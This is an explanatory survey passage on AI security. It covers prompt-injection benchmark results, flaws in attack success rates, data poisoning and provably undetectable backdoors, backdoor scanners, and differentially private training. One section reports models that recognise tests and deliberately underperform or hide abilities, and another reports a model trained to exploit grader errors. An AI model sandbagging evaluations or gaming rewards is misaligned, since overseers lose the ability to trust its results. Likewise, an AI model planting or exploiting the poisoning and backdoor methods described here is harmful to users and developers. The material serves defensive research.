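In a Gray Swan competition in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models and got every model to break its own rules at least once. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that, on a selected set of those attacks, a single attempt worked 20% to 60% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts nearly always worked.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks by GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the late-2025 competition against it, none worked. But when GPT-Red could write new attacks for the same scenarios, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. On the hardest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

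Help Net Security also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which attackers put in the user's own message. OpenAI's figures for its latest model therefore ranged from no failures to failure on almost half of the attacks, depending on the test. GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. But the test with new attacks left out the other protections in OpenAI's products.

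Independent figures have become easier to find. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, though it also tests models privately for the laboratories. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

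Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
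| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 resisted single-message attacks better than Opus 4.6 but did worse in conversations. Nova Micro had the highest attack success rate of the five models in one test and a lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro in the other. Settings also mattered, since turning on Grok's reasoning cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

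### When success rates can be compared

Rankings that change in this way raise the question of what attack success rates measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates meaningfully. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must estimate its own quantity accurately.

Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first, the experimenters drew 392 answers to each harmful request under various settings, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if that answer was harmful. For the second, they drew one answer to each request. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. The higher success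 rate therefore doesn't establish that the first jailbreak is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They drew 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the answers more random, and for 83% of the requests they got at least one answer that the judge labelled harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so even these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least beat repeating a plain request.

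Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps, which the providers' rules don't forbid on any plausible reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a high "attack success rate" without doing anything wrong.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that applies the scoring rule, can distort comparisons too. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

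TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If TPR is 76% and FPR is 16% on the first model, its measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

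### Models that recognise a test

All these statistics assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Kaur cites research in which language models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. A model that can tell when someone is testing it could hide a dangerous ability or refuse requests it would otherwise accept.

How much this weakens a clean result depends on how the recognition works. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test, never fails when it does, and recognises each test prompt independently with 90% probability. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.1%, so the tester needs 2,995 trials instead of 299 to have the same chance of seeing a failure.

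More trials don't help if the model recognises the whole test at once, for example from its format. If an unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising the test and behaving safely throughout, it has at least a 90% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the test contains. Even a million clean trials would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a tenth. Kaur argues more generally that if all the answers depend on one decision by the model, together they can't reveal more than that decision does.

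Testing the attack on a model known to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem either. If that model doesn't recognise tests but the target does, the attack will seem better at telling safe models from unsafe ones than it is. Realistic material can make tests harder to recognise, and Gray Swan based its coding scenarios on transcripts of real sessions for this reason. But testers can't easily confirm that a model was fooled. Someone may also have tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaves only in rare circumstances, and testers may never guess the trigger.

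## Searching a model for planted backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. An outsider can plant one by poisoning the training data, for example by publishing web pages that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. A dishonest trainer can also tamper with the training code, the random numbers used in training, or the finished weights.

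Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because so few inputs trigger it, just as random trials tend to miss the one input that breaks the absolute-value function. If the trigger is a particular pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and a tester who tries a million of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so its benchmark scores look normal.

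### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make poisoning harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage.

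The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion weights, on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

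The team compared the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

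Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without training the models further. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The figure of 250 documents applies to the gibberish experiment, and more complex behaviours may require more.

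The study also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that developers apply before release. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Applying the study's result to very large models is an extrapolation. Kimi K3, for example, has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

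### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A dishonest trainer can do much more than an outsider. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. They prove that in some settings the bank has no practical way to detect this backdoor. Unlike the undecidability results, their proof doesn't require unlimited inputs or running time.

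Let h be a classifier from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the dishonest procedure. A detector A is any program that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and outputs 1 if it concludes that the classifier has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such detector, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for detectors that can only send inputs and see the answers. White-box undetectability is stronger, because it must also hold for detectors that receive all the weights.

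The black-box theorem covers any classifier with large enough inputs and relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the proof, the backdoored classifier checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the honest classifier.

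Suppose a detector could tell the two classifiers apart by querying them. Their answers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the detector must sometimes send such an input. Anyone could then use the detector to forge signatures. They would build the backdoored classifier, which requires only the public key, let the detector query it, and look for a valid signature among the queries. If the detector's probability of outputting 1 differs by one percentage point between the two classifiers, this method forges a signature at least 1% of the time. Secure signatures rule this out, so no efficient black-box detector exists.

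Any efficient black-box test is therefore almost exactly as likely to give a clean result with this backdoor as without it. Kaur's factor Λ is almost exactly 1, so even a perfect red-team result barely changes the odds of such a backdoor. The theorem does not rule out that someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training sets only the output layer. In the main version, the hidden units apply a cosine function. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that looks like Gaussian noise but contains a secret pattern. Recognising the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and modern cryptography relies on those problems being hard.

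Again, a detector would break the assumption. One could use numbers of unknown origin as the hidden layer, train the output layer honestly and run the detector on the result. If the detector could identify backdoored networks, it could also identify the patterned numbers. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so even a proof that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not exclude the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

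The white-box theorem also limits how well verifiers can certify robustness on these networks. Suppose the honest procedure always produced robust classifiers. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored ones, because the key holder can change any of their answers with a small change to the input. If an efficient verifier also certified a noticeable share of the honest ones, it could be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier would therefore leave nearly all the honest classifiers uncertified.

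Language models are outside this class, because their training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. They do prove that further training does not reliably remove backdoors, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but the usual training steps leave its weights unchanged. However, a buyer who tried to train such a network would probably notice that the training had no effect.

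*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided that honest trainers also obfuscate their networks before release. The obfuscation rewrites a program so that, if another program of the same size behaves identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of the two was rewritten.

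The argument starts with an honest network and adds a branch that runs only if the input contains a password that passes a check. At first, almost certainly no password can pass the check, so the network behaves as before and obfuscation hides the addition. The attacker then replaces the check with one that a secret password does pass. The two checks differ only in whether a stored number is truly random or comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose outputs look random. No efficient program can tell the two kinds of number apart, so the honest network and the backdoored one look alike after obfuscation.

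For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that the attacker can hide the password in an ordinary prompt, for example in a pattern of typos. The work is purely theoretical. A buyer can also refuse obfuscated networks. Ordinary weights are hard to read too, but the theorem does not apply to them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some users can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They start from an old method for using a faulty calculator. Suppose the calculator's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and it gets a random 15% of sums wrong, including 2 + 3. The user picks a random number u, asks for 2 + u and 3 − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. The chance that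 any of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so the majority result over many choices of u is almost always right.

The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its n inputs. To estimate the correct output at a point x*, the defence picks two random points on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two answers to calculate the value at x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median. An attacker may have corrupted the answer at x*, but can't predict the random points, and the model has to be accurate on most points to be useful.

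Randomized smoothing would not help here, because it evaluates the model at points near x*, and the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. But extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, the basic version needs errors of at most δ/(20n) at typical points, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the errors at typical points can be at most 1/2,000 of the error guaranteed at x*.

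There is a similar theorem for polynomials, and another for cleaning a whole model if the correct answers follow, for example, a shallow decision tree. Each theorem guarantees that the result is essentially independent of the attacker's choices if the model is accurate on average and the correct answers have the assumed mathematical form. The user can check the accuracy on a random sample, but generally has to take the form on trust. Nobody has found a comparable form for the correct answers to arbitrary prompts, so the method doesn't yet work for general-purpose language models.

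### What poisoned data alone can hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let V be the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If training on m examples labelled by V produces a model that reacts to the triggers, then the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy of V. For the same reason, an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

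Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using inputs of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. Another rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples for this rule, but on new inputs both they and the defender's copies did no better than chance.

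The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because those attackers tamper with the model or its random numbers directly. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, and an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor will rarely have thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko therefore also tested a defender who had only the model and got examples from an existing trigger-reconstruction tool. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, though those with three or more usually needed about three times as many examples. It mostly failed for triggers with ten strings.

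### Reconstructing the trigger

Most scanners of this kind look for a short text that makes a model give the same unusual answer to many unrelated prompts. Some use the weights to find which changes to a candidate trigger would make that answer more likely. In one test in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the score is the share of harmless prompts that produce the suspected answer once the scanner adds its candidate trigger.

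Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It has the model write text without a prompt, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, and uses these pieces to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models.

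If future backdoors resemble those in the test, a scan that finds nothing lowers the odds that a model has a backdoor by a factor of about eight. But an attacker who knows about the scanner can choose a trigger that rarely appears in text the model generates without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

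Scanners can also work without the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests two such methods on six language models, one that feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt and one that repeats the same prompt. Feeding answers back found triggers more often, but the normal drift of a conversation sometimes caused false alarms. If every round were independent and every model alike, 200 rounds would find a trigger in a backdoored model about 99% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm on 29% of clean models. Both false alarms in the study came from Llama 3.2, so the real false alarm rate probably varies a lot between models.

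### Examining activations and comparing models

Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A simple detector can be built by recording them for pairs of contrasting prompts, finding the direction in which they differ, and measuring how far a new prompt's activations point in that direction. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such detectors recognised when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though the contrasting prompts contained no information about the trigger.

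This kind of detector works only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show before release that the model has no backdoor. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and one prompt in a million contains a trigger, there are about 10,000 false alarms for every real trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) applies a similar idea to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a model. It looks for prompts that cause sudden spikes in an adapter's activations.

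If a trusted clean model exists, auditors can compare a suspect model with it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, and flags the model if the most unusual change is larger than any in a set of clean fine-tuned models. This detects a backdoor without the harder task of identifying the trigger. At first, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had trained them in smaller steps than the models used for comparison. After the researchers rescaled the changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test.

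*SpecGuard* (2026) makes the comparison while the model is running. Many servers speed up generation by letting a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. If a trigger activates a backdoor in the large model, a clean draft model won't predict the strange answer, and the acceptance rate falls. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered prompts had an acceptance rate in the normal range. Short answers caused most of the false alarms. The method can fail completely if the draft model learned the same backdoor, which could easily happen if both models trained on the same poisoned data.

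The tests included few clean models, so the false-alarm rates are very uncertain. The last column of the table gives the highest false-alarm rate that each result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, assuming the trials were independent.

| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | Possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack, fixed outputs | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models | 21% of models |
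| Weight comparison, after rescaling | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 models | 39% of models |
| Feeding answers back | 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds | 0.5% of rounds |
| Repeating the same prompt | 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 rounds | 0.25% of rounds |

### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data in advance. Levine and Feizi proposed a way to do this for image classifiers in 2020. The developer divides the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and returns the label that gets the most votes. The developer assigns each example to a group using a fixed calculation on that example's content alone, so adding one example doesn't move any others.

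One poisoned example can therefore corrupt only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead is greater than 2r, no set of r added examples can change the result. For example, if 800 of 1,000 models vote for one label and 150 for the runner-up, the lead is 650, and 324 poisoned examples can't change the answer. The certificate holds for every possible trigger and doesn't depend on detecting anything.

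This defense would be impractical for a large language model. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens. Split among 501 models, that would be about 520 million tokens each, enough for a model with 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. Separately trained models also word their answers differently, which would split the vote. And the certificate assumes an honest trainer, since a dishonest one could corrupt all the models at once.

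### Blind searches for planted behaviour

Detection rates are more convincing when the searchers don't know which backdoor a model has, or whether it has one. In one TrojAI test, about half of the models had a backdoor, triggered by random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Such a test is a good way to compare scanners, but backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would be right in about 99% of its alarms if half of all models had a backdoor, but in only about 8% if one in 1,000 did.

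In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether human auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it had learned the automated graders used in training would reward, including behavior the graders were known to reward by mistake. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the objective by studying the model's activations, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

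The exercise suggests that auditors should have access to the weights and training data, although four teams and one model are a small sample. The task was easier than finding a backdoor, because the hidden objective affected many ordinary conversations and the training data contained clues to it. A backdoor with a rare trigger would leave auditors much less evidence, and a dishonest developer could withhold the incriminating data.

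## Training with a proven limit on leakage

Voting among separately trained models limits how much one training example can change a classifier's answers. Differential privacy limits the example's effect on the trained model itself, and therefore how much anyone can learn about the example from the model. Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006 for statistics computed from databases.

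Older methods remove names and other identifying details from the data. Near and Darais (2023) describe a 1997 failure of this approach in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the standards agency NIST. Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical record in a database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date with the public voter register. She later estimated that these three details uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it treats all information as potentially identifying.

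### What a person is promised

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records. Let D be the records including one patient's, and D′ the same records without hers. The training procedure A uses random numbers, so it can produce many different models from the same data. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

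and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. For example, O could be all the models that reveal the patient's diagnosis in reply to a certain prompt. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, her decision to contribute her record makes such a model at most about 10.5% more likely than it would have been anyway.

Even with a proven limit on leakage, people may still find out something about the patient from the model. If the model learns that a drug often damages the liver, someone who knows that she takes the drug can infer that she is at risk. But they could have inferred this from a model trained without her record.

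The δ term allows rare but complete failures. A procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition if δ is at least 1/n. Near and Darais therefore want δ to be much smaller than 1/n.

The guarantee still holds whatever people later do with the model, such as compressing it or combining its answers with other information. It weakens if the hospital uses the same records again. For example, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1.

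### What ε means for an attacker

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker's test has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it recognises, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. If O is the set of models for which the test answers "member", the definition becomes

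TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows the highest possible true-positive rate when δ is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 30% |

With ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit on the attacker's true-positive rate that is above 100%. Swapping D and D′ in the definition lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still useless. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the limit falls to a meaningful 30%.

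These limits hold for every test, including tests that nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has all the weights and unlimited computing power.

### DP-SGD step by step

Developers usually train networks with differential privacy by a method called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues described in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

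1. Sample a batch. The program includes each training example independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, and it shows which changes to the weights would reduce the error on that example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a limit C, the program scales it down to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
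4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total. Then divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the weights with this noisy average, and start again with a new batch.
6. Calculate the ε and δ of the whole run from q, σ and the number of steps. The program that does this is called a privacy accountant.

Training takes thousands of steps, so adding up a separate ε for each one would give a very large total. A privacy accountant computes a much tighter bound. If every example were in every batch, 100 steps with noise σ would reveal as much as a single step with noise σ/10, because averaging 100 noisy observations reduces the noise only tenfold. Random sampling reduces the leakage further, since most steps don't use a given example and the attacker doesn't know which ones do.

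This calculation is valid only if the program samples data by the method used in the privacy accounting. Google's engineers first loaded their data in uniform batches, then switched to independent sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise (Sinha and McKenna, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The resulting batches vary in size, so the software pads or trims them to a fixed size, and the privacy accounting has to allow for this.

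### A small trusted part for a large model

If two training runs, one with the patient's record and one without it, have reached the same weights, clipping ensures that her record changes the next total by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so it partly hides this change. The same argument applies to the next step, and the accountant combines the steps.

This proof doesn't depend on the number of weights, the design of the network or the meaning of the gradients, so it would hold for a network with a trillion weights. The network only has to compute each gradient from one example and the current weights, without using other examples from the batch. The proof also covers an attacker who sees the weights after every step.

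For this property, the trusted computing base (TCB) contains the code for sampling, clipping, noise and accounting, along with the hardware and software it runs on. Nobody has to understand the learned weights. The random numbers must also stay secret, since an attacker who knows the noise can subtract it. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library that provides this code, and Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own. A bug in any of the code can void the proof, which is one reason people also measure how much a model leaks.

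The clipping and noise steps work much like Anderson's reference monitor, including the requirement that nothing may bypass them. If a developer looks at the private records to choose the vocabulary or training settings, information from them can reach the model without being included in the accountant's total.

The guarantee holds only if the developer followed the training procedure, and the finished weights don't show whether they did. It also covers only training data. If the bank from the earlier example puts customer records into a model's prompt, differentially private training doesn't stop the model from repeating them.

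### VaultGemma and the cost of privacy

Noise makes learning harder, especially in large networks. The size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the useful signal grows with the number of examples in the batch. Developers therefore use much larger batches and smaller models than they otherwise would.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on models with up to 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. For training that used 10^22 arithmetic operations, the best model had about 100 million weights with privacy and about 10 billion without. With 100 million people's records and ε = 1, the benefit of more computing power levelled off at about 10^20 operations and a model with 114 million weights. To improve the model further, a developer needs more people's data or a larger ε.

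Google used an extended version of these results to plan VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion weights that it released in September 2025. Google's *vaultgemma-1b* page described it as the largest open language model the company knew of that was trained with differential privacy from the start. No larger one seems to have appeared since, given that a September 2026 study, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

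The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, gives these details:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protected unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Noise σ | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU chips |

Comparing the noise with the signal helps explain the large batch size. With C = 1 and a billion weights, the noise in each step has a length of about 19,000. The signal is the sum of the batch's clipped gradients. For a full batch, its length is at most 517,989, and in practice much less because the gradients point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the signal.

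The data make up about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence has roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch, and the training run uses it about four times. A fairly low noise level was therefore enough for ε = 2.

The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or 53,000 per weight, whereas developers often aim for about 20 in ordinary training. Training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That would be enough to train a model with about 50 billion weights without privacy, at 20 tokens per weight.

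The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model trained without a privacy guarantee, and with the largest version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 1.5 billion weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | About 0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
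| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | About 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary, although VaultGemma still scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The privacy guarantee directly causes part of the large gap on TriviaQA, because a model trained with a small ε can hardly learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, whether that fact is a patient's diagnosis or the capital of a small country.

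### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends as much on the protected unit as on ε. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit.

If a secret appears in k sequences, the inequality must be applied k times to compare the data with and without it, so the guaranteed ε grows to kε. With ε = 2, seven copies of a one-sequence document give a value of 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million. The stated guarantee then gives hardly any protection against membership inference. It is even weaker for a phone number that appears on 50 web pages.

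Near and Darais recommend user-level protection, which covers everything one user contributed, as the safest default. They warn that protecting only single events can hide one taxi trip without hiding where the passenger lives, because the passenger goes home every day. User-level protection usually requires a limit on the number of examples per user and more noise for the same ε.

Google defends its choice of the sequence as a natural unit for this data. Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection would be better when it is clear which data belong to which user, but web text rarely comes with a record of who wrote it. Even a complete record would not show whose secrets each text contains, because a person's secrets often appear in text that other people wrote.

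*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) makes the secret the unit of protection and allows different levels of protection for different secrets. This is closer to what people care about. But developers then have to know which secrets to protect and where they appear, which gives up one advantage of differential privacy, that nobody has to decide which information is sensitive. For web data, the sequence-level guarantee is best understood as a limit on memorising individual passages rather than a guarantee of each person's privacy.

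### Private fine-tuning of a web-trained model

Most organisations can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they take one that a developer has already trained on web text without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own records. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a model that suggests code to programmers.

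The VaultGemma team, following Tramèr and colleagues, objects that calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning was private creates a false sense of security. The original model may have memorised personal details from the web, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. The risk is greater with open-weight models, because attackers can examine all the weights. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web text without people's explicit consent, so text isn't fair to use just because it is online.

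Defenders of private fine-tuning make a narrower claim. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) defines the threat as someone extracting the fine-tuning records, and aims to protect only those records. Sinha also worked on VaultGemma, and the two positions are compatible. The proof takes the original weights as a fixed starting point, so the hospital's guarantee to its patients holds however the first developer trained the model. The only exception is information that was also in the original training data.

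Near and Darais discuss a similar case, in which an organisation publishes some statistics with differential privacy and others without it. The unprotected release doesn't weaken the guarantee for the protected statistics, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the unprotected ones. A developer should therefore say "differentially private with respect to the fine-tuning records" rather than call the whole model private.

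Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics written after GPT-J's training data ended, so the model could not have seen them before. The model then wrote articles on those topics, and a program measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported.

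| Version of GPT-J | Supported claims, AI topics |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% |

The differences are small, and the one between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant in this test. But human raters also found fewer supported claims in the privately fine-tuned model's articles. In another experiment, a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. When these models haven't learned a fact, they often state something false instead of leaving it out, which would be a serious problem in a hospital.

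### Whether a large ε means anything

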